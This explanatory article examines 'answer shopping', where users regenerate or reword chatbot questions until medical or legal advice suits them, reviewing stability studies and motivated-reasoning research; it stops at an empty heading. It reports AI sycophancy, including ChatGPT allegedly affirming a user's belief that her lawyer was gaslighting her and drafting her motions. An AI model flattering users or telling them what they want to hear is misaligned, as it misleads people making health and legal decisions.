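# Regenerating AI answers until one suits: picking medical and legal advice from a chatbot

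## What happens when a user asks a chatbot to answer again?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask chatbots medical and legal questions, and may get a different answer when they ask the same question again. In answer shopping, a person who dislikes the first answer keeps asking until they get one they like, then disregards the others. The name echoes doctor shopping, in which a patient goes from doctor to doctor until one gives the diagnosis or prescription the patient wants.

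In one invented example, a woman who has felt pressure in her chest since the morning asks a chatbot whether it can wait until after the weekend. The chatbot says she should see a doctor today. In another, a man who signed a settlement with an insurer a year ago, took the money and has regretted it since asks whether he can reopen the case. The chatbot says he almost certainly can't. Both hoped for a different answer, and both can press a button to generate another.

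A real lawsuit describes a case like this man's. In its complaint against OpenAI, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. He replied that she couldn't because she had signed a release. She then allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and the chatbot answered yes. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The court refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." The insurer says more than 60 filings followed across two lawsuits. Its suit against OpenAI was still pending in October 2026, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described it.

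Apart from the court's ruling, this account comes from one side. The complaint also doesn't describe the chatbot answering the same question repeatedly. A lawyer gave the unwelcome answer, and the chatbot seems to have given the welcome one the first time it was asked. The case is better evidence of how much a person can do on the basis of a welcome answer than of how people use the retry button.

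### How chance gets into an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The software then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could reasonably continue with "right", "around" or "back".

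Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula: the probability of a token with score *z* is exp(*z*/*T*), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the only possible tokens are "right", "around" and "back", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the setting that Shyr and colleagues used for their medical tests, "right" rises to about 87% and "back" falls below 2%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely token every time.

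Small differences can grow, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. An answer that happens to begin "Chest pressure often comes from" will probably go on to list muscle strain and heartburn, while one that begins "Chest pressure that lasts for hours" is more likely to recommend going to the emergency room. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and sampling applies to that text too.

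Each answer is one sample from the answers the model could have given. Two samples nearly always differ in wording, which matters little by itself. Shyr and colleagues give the example of "The diagnosis is meningitis" and "Diagnosis is meningitis". A change in the conclusion matters more to the woman with chest pressure, and her chance of seeing one depends on how probable the model makes each conclusion. If nearly all the probability is on "see a doctor today", she can press the button many times and get the same advice in new sentences. If it is split more evenly, a second or third answer may well tell her to wait. In Shyr and colleagues' study, the consistency of the answers varied with the model, the prompt and the kind of case.

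Both sides in the Nippon suit describe ChatGPT as "predicting the most appropriate sequence of words". That phrase omits the random selection of words, and it could lead a reader to think that there is one most appropriate sequence and that the user has received it.

Ordinary chat apps don't let users set the temperature, and even a temperature of 0 would not guarantee identical answers. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size changes with the load. This slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks.

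### What a new chat leaves out

A language model by itself does not remember having answered a question before, as a human adviser would. It has access to a conversation only through the input, the text that the app sends with each request. Within one chat, the app resends the earlier messages each time, so a later answer can take account of them. A new chat has no earlier messages, so the model answers as if nobody had asked before, and nothing makes the new answer match one from an hour ago. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature* (2025) described OpenAI's option to split a conversation into parallel threads as a reminder that chatbots "aren't people with fixed viewpoints".

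A chatbot with a memory feature may not start a new conversation from scratch. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the app can use details from past chats, saved notes, files and connected email. It does not keep every detail or search the history for every response, so the user cannot easily tell whether yesterday's answer is part of today's input. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* reports that Claude's memory became available to all users, free and paid, in March 2026. It is on by default for individual plans.

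Memory may affect the two invented cases differently. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* includes health, but not settlement disputes, in its list of sensitive topics that Claude does not store unless the user opts in. Under the default settings, the woman's second chat should begin without her symptoms, while the man's may begin with a note that he is unhappy with his settlement and wants it undone. His second answer would then come from a different input, even if he pasted in the same question.

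ChatGPT users can start almost fresh. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* describes an "Unpersonalized" option that uses no memory or custom instructions, though limited safety information from earlier chats may still carry over in rare, high-risk situations.

### Four ways of asking again

Someone who dislikes an answer can press the regenerate button, ask the same question in a new chat, reword it, or push back in the original chat. These feel similar to the user, but the model receives different input in each case.

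| Way of asking again | What the woman with chest pressure does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate button | Presses the button under the answer | The same input as before, without the first answer |
| Same question, new chat | Pastes her question into an empty chat | The question alone, plus anything that memory adds |
| Reworded question | Changes it to "It's probably indigestion, can it wait?" | A different question, without the first answer if she edits the old message or opens a new chat |
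| Pushing back | Replies "Are you sure? It isn't that bad" | The question, the first answer and her objection |

Cloudscape Design System's *Response regeneration* (2025), an Amazon guide for people who design chat software, compares regeneration to reshuffling a deck of cards, because the model receives exactly the same input and only the sampling changes. If the user regenerates an earlier answer, the app deletes every message after it. Gemini has no later messages to delete, since it only lets users regenerate the most recent response, according to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*.

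A retry does not always send the same input to the same model. On the chat service described in Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*, the retry icon also offers "Add Details" and "More Concise", which both add an instruction to the input. A retry may also use a different model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's default setting in June 2026 could choose for each request between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that a user who reaches the limit on settings that use more reasoning may get answers from another available model, so someone who retries often enough could cause a switch without noticing. If the chatbot searches the web before answering, a second search may also find different pages.

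A new chat leaves out whatever else the user typed in the old one. If the woman mentioned her age and blood pressure three messages before her question, and then pastes only the question into an empty chat, the second answer is based on less information than the first and may be less cautious for that reason alone. ChatGPT's "Branch in a new chat" command copies the whole conversation up to the point where the user made the branch, so it is not a fresh start.

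When a user rewords a question, the answer can change because of the new wording or by chance. Shyr and colleagues separate these effects using two terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement under conditions that differ in a planned way. They measured repeatability by running each medical case 100 times with identical instructions, and reproducibility by comparing five differently worded sets of instructions. Without such comparisons, a user who rewords a question once and gets a new answer cannot tell whether the wording or chance made the difference.

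A user who rewords a question may also build the hoped-for answer into it. The man with the settlement may begin with "Can I reopen my case?" and, after a discouraging answer, try "What are the grounds for reopening a settlement?" The second question presupposes that grounds exist. An accurate answer would list a few narrow exceptions, which he may read as a yes even though they don't contradict the model's earlier answer. The complaint alleges that Dela Torre made a request of this kind, asking ChatGPT for advice on how to vacate the agreement, and that it then produced arguments for doing so.

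Pushing back differs from the other three because the rejected answer stays in the input, along with a sign that the user did not like it. The next answer is a reply to that objection, so it is a poor independent check on the first. Typing "try again" also counts as pushing back, since the Cloudscape guide treats it as a new prompt read in context, unlike pressing the button. Retyping the question with little or no change counts too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a paper on training models from user conversations, calls such messages "re-attempts without feedback". In one example, a user asks for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, gets a list, and sends the same request with only the word "Best" added. The repeated request shows that something was wrong with the list, but not what.

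### Where answer shopping begins

Most reasons for asking again are innocent. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* tells users to click "Regenerate" when a response fails, and the Cloudscape guide gives the example of a user who stops an overly technical answer and asks for another. Both kinds of user are replacing an answer they could not use. The wallpaper user wanted a better pick from many acceptable answers, and choosing a favorite from several lists of ideas does no harm. Whether chest pressure can wait is a different kind of question, because waiting does not become safer when it is the advice in one of four answers.

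Adding a fact left out before is not answer shopping either. If the woman remembers that she had a stent put in last year, or the man that he signed a blank page and saw the terms only later, the right answer may be different, and it is sensible to ask again. The distinction is less clear when someone adds only the facts that favor the answer they want. A fair test is whether they would have added the detail if they had liked the first answer.

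A second opinion is harder to tell apart from answer shopping, because in both cases the woman can press the button once and read a new answer. If she wanted to test the first answer and will weigh both whatever the new one says, she has sought a second opinion, although from the same source. If she would have stopped at a first answer that told her to wait, and means to keep asking until she gets one that does, she is answer shopping. The difference lies in her stopping rule, which is how she decides when to stop asking, and in what she does with the answers she has already read. It doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so she would be answer shopping even if the advice to wait were right.

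Software can make earlier answers easier to disregard by hiding them. Gemini shows arrows for moving between versions of an answer. ChatGPT has had similar arrows, but a user complained in *Urgent regression* (2026), a post on OpenAI's forum, that they sometimes disappeared when the page reloaded. Someone who returns to such a chat a day later may find a single answer saying the problem can wait, with no sign of the earlier ones.

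Users' reasons for asking again are even harder to trace. A company can count from its chat logs how often users press the button, but a woman who wants a second opinion produces the same entry as one who wants permission to stay home.

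## Do people keep asking until they get the answer they want?

Some people probably do, but nobody knows how many. Several research teams have counted repeated and reworded requests to chatbots, but none separated users who wanted a welcome answer from those who wanted a usable one, and none singled out health or legal questions. The stronger evidence comes from psychology experiments on when people stop looking for information, though these didn't involve chatbots.

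### What the counts include

Estimates of how often people retry depend heavily on what counts as a retry. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, sorted users' messages by how they related to earlier ones. Only 2.9% re-attempted or revised the previous task, while 57% extended or built on it. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study, found at least one follow-up message in 61.5% of conversations. The share was 69.2% for planning and advice, probably the closest category to medical and legal questions. The study counted follow-ups of any kind, so they could be retries, objections or the next question.

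Participants in *MonitrLLM* reported a failure in 30% of conversations with follow-ups and 12% of those without. They may well have asked again because the first answer disappointed them. But they decided for themselves what counted as a failure, so the figures don't show whether the answers were wrong, vague or merely unwelcome.

The rate at which people reword requests can mislead, because they reword for different reasons. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (2026) reports that on a creative design service, the rate was 44.4% in the chat assistant and 33.1% in the search gallery. Gallery users reworded because the results were irrelevant, while chat users mostly wanted to adjust something the assistant had made, with requests such as "make it bluer". On a medical question, the same kind of count would include both requests for clarification, such as "explain that in simpler terms",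 and challenges to the answer, such as "are you sure it can't wait?"

It is even harder to tell from a transcript when someone has pressed the regenerate button. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and treated rephrasing as one of four kinds of negative feedback. They labeled the messages that users typed after their first one, so their method can't detect regeneration, which adds no typed message. Automatic labeling was also often wrong. An OpenAI model picked the right category only 49% of the time in the conversations that the researchers had labeled in full by hand.

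The clearest evidence that people repeat an unchanged request comes from programming. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* (2025) examined about 100,000 requests to a tool that edits code. Roughly 7% were exact repeats of the previous prompt, sent within ten minutes, and in rare cases a developer sent the same prompt up to 13 times. Developers can often run the new code to see whether it works, but the woman with chest pressure can't test a new answer that way.

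A user who repeats a request may not be dissatisfied with the earlier answer. One user in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* asked for 20 summer camp themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more. The researchers classified the last message as a re-attempt without feedback, but the user may have liked both lists and wanted a third.

Restarts are difficult to count because they split one person's attempts across several chats. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) linked chats by user, following 7,955 people through about 140,000 WildChat sessions. However, it analyzed only the first message of each session, and its data left out direct requests for information, which would include many medical and legal questions. The study found that users settle into fixed ways of asking within a few sessions. Someone who finds a wording that gets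 agreement might therefore keep using it, but the study didn't test that.

In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) asked 17 people, most of them technology professionals, how they usually correct earlier input to a chatbot, and let them choose more than one method. Sixteen sent a follow-up message, twelve edited an earlier prompt and sent it again, and four started a new chat. The options didn't include the regenerate button, and the survey was about fixing mistakes rather than avoiding unwelcome answers.

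The most complete description of answer shopping is an anecdote from a January 2026 thread about ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on the technology forum Hacker News. A commenter described a friend who trusted ChatGPT more than his doctors. When the chatbot disagreed or advised caution, the friend blamed oversensitive guardrails, deleted the conversation and started over with an adjusted prompt. He kept going until he had an answer he could send his friends as proof that he was right. According to the commenter, the friend ended up taking so many supplements that he was badly damaging his liver. The account is secondhand, with no chats or medical records to support it. If it's accurate, the friend was answer shopping, though he changed his wording between attempts instead of just regenerating answers to the same prompt.

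### When people stop looking

In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), which the blog Decision Science News describes, Ditto and Lopez tested how people respond to unwelcome medical news. Participants put saliva on a test strip that never changed color. The experimenters told some that green would mean good news and others that it would mean bad news, so an unchanged strip was unwelcome to the first group and welcome to the second. The first group waited longer before accepting the result and was more likely to test again.

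Both groups saw the same strip, so the difference came from what they believed it meant. In another experiment in the paper, people turned over cards to learn about a student. Those who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while those who liked him kept going in search of something nice to say. In both experiments, people needed less information to accept a conclusion they preferred.

A more charitable explanation is that a bad test result is surprising as well as unwelcome to people who feel well, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result. In *Biased Reasoning*, Renner studied people who had their cholesterol measured twice at a community health screening. They discounted a bad first reading only if they hadn't expected it, and a bad second reading only if it was inconsistent with the first. They also didn't accept good news unconditionally. If chatbot users behave similarly,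 the man with the settlement might accept a discouraging answer once a second one matched it, in which case he would have sought a second opinion, whatever he had hoped to read.

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, designed an experiment to separate what people want from what they think is likely. In it, 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then judged which of the two the factory mainly made. Correct judgments earned a reward. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory, gaining points if they were in that kind and losing points if they were in the other. These points didn't depend on their answer, so a wishful judgment earned them nothing.

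Participants still stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they decided they were in the factory they hoped for. They mistook an unwelcome factory for a welcome one 31% of the time and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second study with 92 people found the same pattern. The bias was modest, with participants judging 53.7% of the factories to be the kind they wanted.

Gesiarz and colleagues explained the pattern with a drift-diffusion model, which represents a judgment as a running total of evidence that moves between two thresholds, one for each conclusion, until it reaches one of them. The model fitted their data best when the total started slightly nearer the threshold for the welcome conclusion and also moved faster toward it. More evidence can overcome the head start, but it is less able to correct the faster movement, because people give too much weight to each new piece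 of welcome evidence. A chatbot user with the same bias could read several discouraging answers and one encouraging answer, and still give the encouraging one too much weight.

Control over the search seems to matter too. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants gathered more information about an option they had already chosen, especially if they felt confident in the choice. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. Chatbot users have this control because they decide when to stop asking. In *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, beliefs that people formed by seeking out pleasant information were more positive and more confidently held than beliefs based on less biased information. Answer shopping could therefore leave someone feeling well informed, particularly someone who already trusted the source. Fortune (2026) cites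 a University of Pennsylvania survey in which more than 60% of Americans called AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable.

However, Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people reach a conclusion they want only if they can construct a reasonable-seeming justification for it. A chatbot can write that justification for them, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre. The friend in the Hacker News story could also justify ignoring the cautious answers by blaming them on the guardrails.

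### Why new wording can do more than a plain retry

Participants in the saliva strip and factory experiments could look for longer, but they couldn't change what they would see. Chatbot users can change the answers they get, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* connects this tendency to the human evaluators who judge models' answers. Evaluators can approve of an answer because it is flattering or agreeable, even if it is no better.

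Regenerating an answer normally doesn't change the chance that the next one will be welcome, but rewording the question can raise it. Suppose that each time the woman with chest pressure gets an answer, she has a 10% chance of reading that she can wait, and that calling the problem "probably indigestion" would raise the chance to 40%. With these invented figures, she would need about five answers to the original question to match her chance with one answer to the reworded question (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%).

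*Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) describes how this could happen. If a question assumes that a treatment works or a legal strategy is sound, the chatbot's answer may assume it too. In a long conversation, later answers build on earlier ones, and the assumption can become entrenched. Du names medical and legal guidance as areas of particular risk, but the article is conceptual and contains no measurements.

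The same reasoning suggests that a user who objects in the original chat may win the model's agreement, or may get more answers consistent with its cautious first one. MIT Sloan reports that researchers found a model responded with persuasion when users questioned its answers, so someone who objects may get a more forceful defense of the advice they disliked. The Hacker News commenter's friend deleted the chat and adjusted his prompt, which removed the earlier warning but still let him use what he had learned about wording.

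*The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ibrahim and others showing that training models to be warmer makes them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users express vulnerability. A frightened person who asks for reassurance might therefore get a worse answer than someone who asks the same question calmly.

Shi and colleagues also had 34 people compare manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. Participants readily noticed unsupported agreement but often took flattery for normal chatbot behavior. Most resisted replies they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred manipulative replies that felt comforting or convenient. People in that group may accept a chatbot's answer even when they recognize that it is just being agreeable.

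None of these works measured how often an objection or a new wording reverses a medical or legal answer. But some people who want to hear that a serious problem can wait will be told so the first time they ask. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions, to check whether the tool recommended care quickly enough. The tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies.

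### Good reasons to ask again

A person may also ask again because the chatbot misunderstood. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), a study of misunderstandings between people and chatbots, lists misread intent, ambiguity and irrelevant context among the reasons for starting over. A health chatbot may not have asked for a crucial detail. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, says these tools need to get much better at drawing out information that patients don't know is relevant.

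People also restart some chats to clear away mistakes and outdated details, which can build up in a long conversation and continue to affect the answers. When Barry and Hines let participants edit the whole conversation, the participants became less inclined to abandon it for a new one.

A needless refusal is another good reason to ask again, though probably not a common one. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and were no more common among responses that drew negative feedback. But those collections cover all kinds of topics, and the WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Chatbots may now be more cautious about health questions. Fortune reports that in November 2025 OpenAI changed its usage policies to scale back ChatGPT's ability to give medical advice. It is also sensible to ask for a clearer answer when the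 first is too vague to help.

Anxiety can make people ask again even after a welcome answer. Someone who is told that a symptom is harmless may feel better for an hour, then doubt the answer and ask again. This differs from answer shopping, which ends when the person gets the answer they want.

Others turn to a chatbot because they can't reach a professional. Sacra's *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats* reports that many health conversations in a January 2026 OpenAI study took place outside normal clinic hours. When clinics are closed, asking the chatbot again may be the easiest way to check its first answer. Several people in the Hacker News thread also complained that doctors had too little time for complicated problems.

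One commenter had an uncle with slurred speech and poor balance, which doctors had attributed to dementia. The commenter asked a chatbot for the three most likely explanations and took them all to the uncle's doctor, who reluctantly agreed to look into the second. The commenter says that explanation was correct and that surgery cured the uncle. This is also an anecdote, but the family brought the doctor every answer instead of picking one.

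## How often does asking again change a medical or legal answer?

Regenerating an answer nearly always changes its wording but usually not its recommendation. Estimates of how often the recommendation changes vary widely, partly because researchers have tested different models on different questions and counted changes differently.

*Ask Again* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity rarely repeated their wording when asked identical questions many times. The questions were not medical or legal. Even on Gemini, which repeated itself most, only about one pair of answers in 1,600 had the same text. Waiting a few minutes between attempts did not change how similar the answers were. Hidden changes of model can't explain much of the variation, since only 4 of 20,000 ChatGPT answers carried the label of a different version.

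Some studies ask a model the same question repeatedly and count the questions on which at least one answer reached a different conclusion. Others report stability, the share of answers that give the model's most common conclusion. If a model names the same winner of a lawsuit in 19 answers out of 20, the question counts as changed by the first measure, but its stability is 95%, and asking again would probably produce the same winner.

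### Legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested three models on 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used a language model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, with the names changed and no hint of who had won. They then asked each of the three models 20 times per case which party should prevail, with the temperature set to 0.

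When asked the same questions repeatedly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners on 10.6% of them, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions got the same answer almost every time. A user with one of those questions might have had to regenerate the answer many times to see the other conclusion.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. In one case, the models upheld a restriction on commercial speech only when they found that it went no further than necessary. A user who compared two such answers could not have ruled out either one for bad reasoning.

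Even sound legal analysis can fail to predict a ruling. The models agreed with the court's decision only 46% to 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem, because the judges had disagreed too and the summaries gave both sides equally strong arguments.

These rates come from hard questions and old models, so we can infer little from them about the man with the settlement, whose case may not be close. In the study, questions that were unstable for one model were often stable for another. Only 24 of the 500 were unstable for all three, about twice as many as chance alone would produce. Whether a retry could change the answer therefore depended heavily on the chatbot.

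Newer models have been more consistent on narrower legal tasks. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labeled legal documents, and its labels differed between identical requests in about 4% to 10% of comparisons, depending on the task setup. It gave the same label in all twelve responses for 25 of the 30 items, but four of those 25 labels were wrong, so regenerating would not have exposed the mistakes.

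A more open-ended task produced more variation. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports on a model that picked out the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, with identical settings. Both runs found the same issues in 30 of the judgments, but in each of the other 20, at least one issue appeared in only one run. If something similar happens with legal advice, a second answer could contradict nothing in the first and still add a possible claim.

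None of this newer work repeated the test on the 500 split appeals, so it's unclear how much of the apparent improvement comes from better models and how much from easier questions.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle the matter

The models that judged the appeals gave varying answers even at a temperature of 0, probably because of the rounding differences described earlier. Computers store most fractions approximately, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the total. In a common number format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6.

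Such differences may also have causes other than changing batch sizes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that a company may send identical requests to servers with different hardware, or split the work among processors in different ways. *STALE* (2026), a study of AI memory, also lists differences in how providers implement the same model. Outsiders can't tell which cause produced a particular difference, because the companies don't publish the details of their systems.

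More randomness doesn't necessarily make conclusions less stable. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and whose temperature was fixed at 1. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions (28%), and the researchers calculated a 96% chance that it was truly more stable than GPT-4o at temperature 0. They suggested that longer reasoning might make outcomes more consistent, but couldn't test this.

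### Medical dilemmas that divide doctors

The strongest evidence of stable advice comes from Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* They wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable but incompatible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times at a temperature of 1, and 25 US physicians answered each dilemma once.

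The researchers measured disagreement using entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly between two options. If a share *p* of the answers favors one option, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). When nine answers agree and one differs, the entropy is about 0.47, so even one different answer in ten raises it noticeably.

Eleven of the twelve models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas (a median entropy of 0). Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did so on at least three quarters of them. Ten identical answers don't rule out a rare minority answer, but they suggest that a user would have to ask many times to get one.

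The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. If the woman with chest pressure had a dilemma that divided the 25 physicians this way, two of them chosen at random would disagree about 42% of the time. When Chandak and colleagues reran the original cases on three leading models, the recommendation changed far less often, only 3% of the time.

That comparison is between different doctors and repeated answers from the same model. The physicians answered each case only once, so nobody knows how often one of them would have changed their mind. They were volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centers, and the cases were chosen to be difficult. Doctors presumably agree much more on routine questions.

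Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on a different task. They compared 137 physicians with seven models that answered the same survey in the role of 137 simulated physicians. Each rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to discuss services such as cancer screening and diet advice. The median standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread, was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models and 0.77 to 1.39 for the physicians. The models' ratings varied less even though each simulated physician had a different age, sex and work history, so repeating an identical prompt would probably have produced even less variation.

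In Chandak and colleagues' study, there was, on average, almost no correlation between how much a model's answers to a case varied and how much physicians disagreed about it. A chatbot may therefore give the same recommendation ten times on a question that evenly divides doctors, so the woman couldn't tell from the consistency of its answers whether doctors would agree.

Different models often favored different values, such as a patient's freedom to choose or the avoidance of harm. Asking a different chatbot may therefore be more likely to produce a new recommendation than regenerating the answer. The legal study's results are consistent with this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on the winner 79% of the time, so switching between them would have changed about one answer in five.

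### Medical answers that did change

Dilemmas with two listed options are unlike most questions patients ask. Özer and Gedikoğlu Pirim (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Assessing the reliability of AI-generated responses to patient-oriented lung cancer questions*. They put 79 questions to the free web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each, in a new browser session every time. Two thoracic surgeons then judged whether a patient would understand the same thing from all five answers.

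All five answers were equivalent for 96.2% of the 79 questions on ChatGPT and Gemini and 88.6% on Claude, a difference that could have been chance. In the remaining questions, 3 each on ChatGPT and Gemini and 9 on Claude, at least one answer differed in a way that might matter to a patient. But the researchers tested only general information about lung cancer and left out questions that depended on a patient's individual circumstances, so the woman's question about her own chest would not have qualified.

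Triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, is closer to her situation. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave 50 short notes, like those a nurse writes during a phone call, to GPT-5.2. The model assigned each patient to one of five levels of urgency, and the researchers repeated the test ten times. The level changed at least once for 10 of the 50 patients when the model relied on its own knowledge, and for 13 when it had to search the web first.

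Individual answers changed less often than those counts suggest. On average, 94.6% of a patient's runs gave that patient's most common level without web search, and 92.2% did with it. If the woman's first answer were the model's usual one, the chance of a different level on the next try would be about 5% based on these averages, or 8% with web search. But the chance varied widely between patients. Without web search, the model gave the same answer in all ten runs for four patients in five. For the rest, roughly a quarter of the runs differed from the usual level.

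Consistent advice was sometimes wrong. The model without web search gave 12 of the 50 patients the wrong urgency level in all ten runs. Most of its errors overstated the urgency, so someone hoping to hear that a problem could wait would often have received the same overly cautious answer every time they asked.

The most variable results come from a task with no fixed list of answers. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on the records of patients in England's public health service. The model reviewed each record for any problems with the patient's medicines and proposed what to do about them. Another model scored each review from 0 to 1 by comparing it with an expert clinician's judgment.

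Over ten runs, only 14.2% of the patients received reviews that the researchers classed as highly consistent, meaning that their scores had a standard deviation below 0.1. The gap between a patient's best and worst scores averaged 0.55. Errors by the scoring model explain little of this variation, since its scores varied only about a fifth as much when it scored the same review again. However, the scores measure how well each review agreed with the clinician, so they don't directly show how much the reviews differed from each other. Two reviews could make different mistakes and get the same score, or recommend the same main change and get different scores because one missed a minor problem.

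The same reviews were much more consistent on the simpler question of whether the patient had any problem that needed action. When the first run found a problem, later runs also found one 96.4% of the time, but when the first run found none, later runs also found none only 62.9% of the time. Asking again would seldom have removed a warning for a user who wanted to hear that their medicines were fine, while a user told that everything was fine had more than a one-in-three chance of getting a warning on the next try. The model was instructed to look for problems, which may have caused some of this imbalance.

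Results vary just as widely in other medical studies. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies of AI advice for the meetings at which specialists plan cancer treatment. Only 9 of them had repeated any question. In one, only 32% of ChatGPT's answers about breast cancer patients were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the question. In another, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were consistent every time. The two studies used different models, patients and definitions of consistency, so they don't show that one company's models are more consistent than the other's.

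### How much more does new wording change?

Chandak and colleagues also tested reworded versions of their dilemmas. Repeating the identical question changed 3% of recommendations, while paraphrasing it changed fewer than 9%, even when the paraphrase replaced every word in the sentences that bore on the dilemma. Reversing the values at stake in those sentences changed 23%. The models responded mainly to the question's meaning, though a paraphrase was up to three times as likely as an identical repeat to change the recommendation.

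A patient's tone can also change the answer. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether patients could look after themselves at home, should see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. They then made the patients' descriptions slightly more emphatic or hesitant, for example by saying that a patient's arms "really" hurt when sneezing. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians on 91.7% of the original decisions, and its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points with the emphatic wording.

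That drop exaggerates the effect of tone. The researchers changed the tone only in questions from two of their four collections, one of which, a set of Reddit posts, was harder for everyone. Physicians' accuracy on tests and referrals also fell on the emphatic versions, from 92.1% to 84.5%.

A fairer comparison kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority gave the same advice before and after the rewrite, and matched each new version to its original. Averaged over changes in both tone and the patient's stated gender, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points. Across the five models, the fall ranged from 1.3 to 14.2 points. The models therefore sometimes changed their advice when doctors saw no reason to. These figures can't be compared directly with the 3% in Chandak and colleagues' study, because this study doesn't give the rate at which identical repeats changed, and a fall in accuracy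 can hide changes in opposite directions.

According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Not ready for the bench*, changing the format of a question about the meaning of legal language could lead a model to "wildly different conclusions". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes how other researchers made subtle changes to such questions to get the opposite judgment, and succeeded. Someone who rewords a legal question until the answer suits them is doing something similar, though perhaps without realizing it.

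### When a plain retry is likely to change the advice

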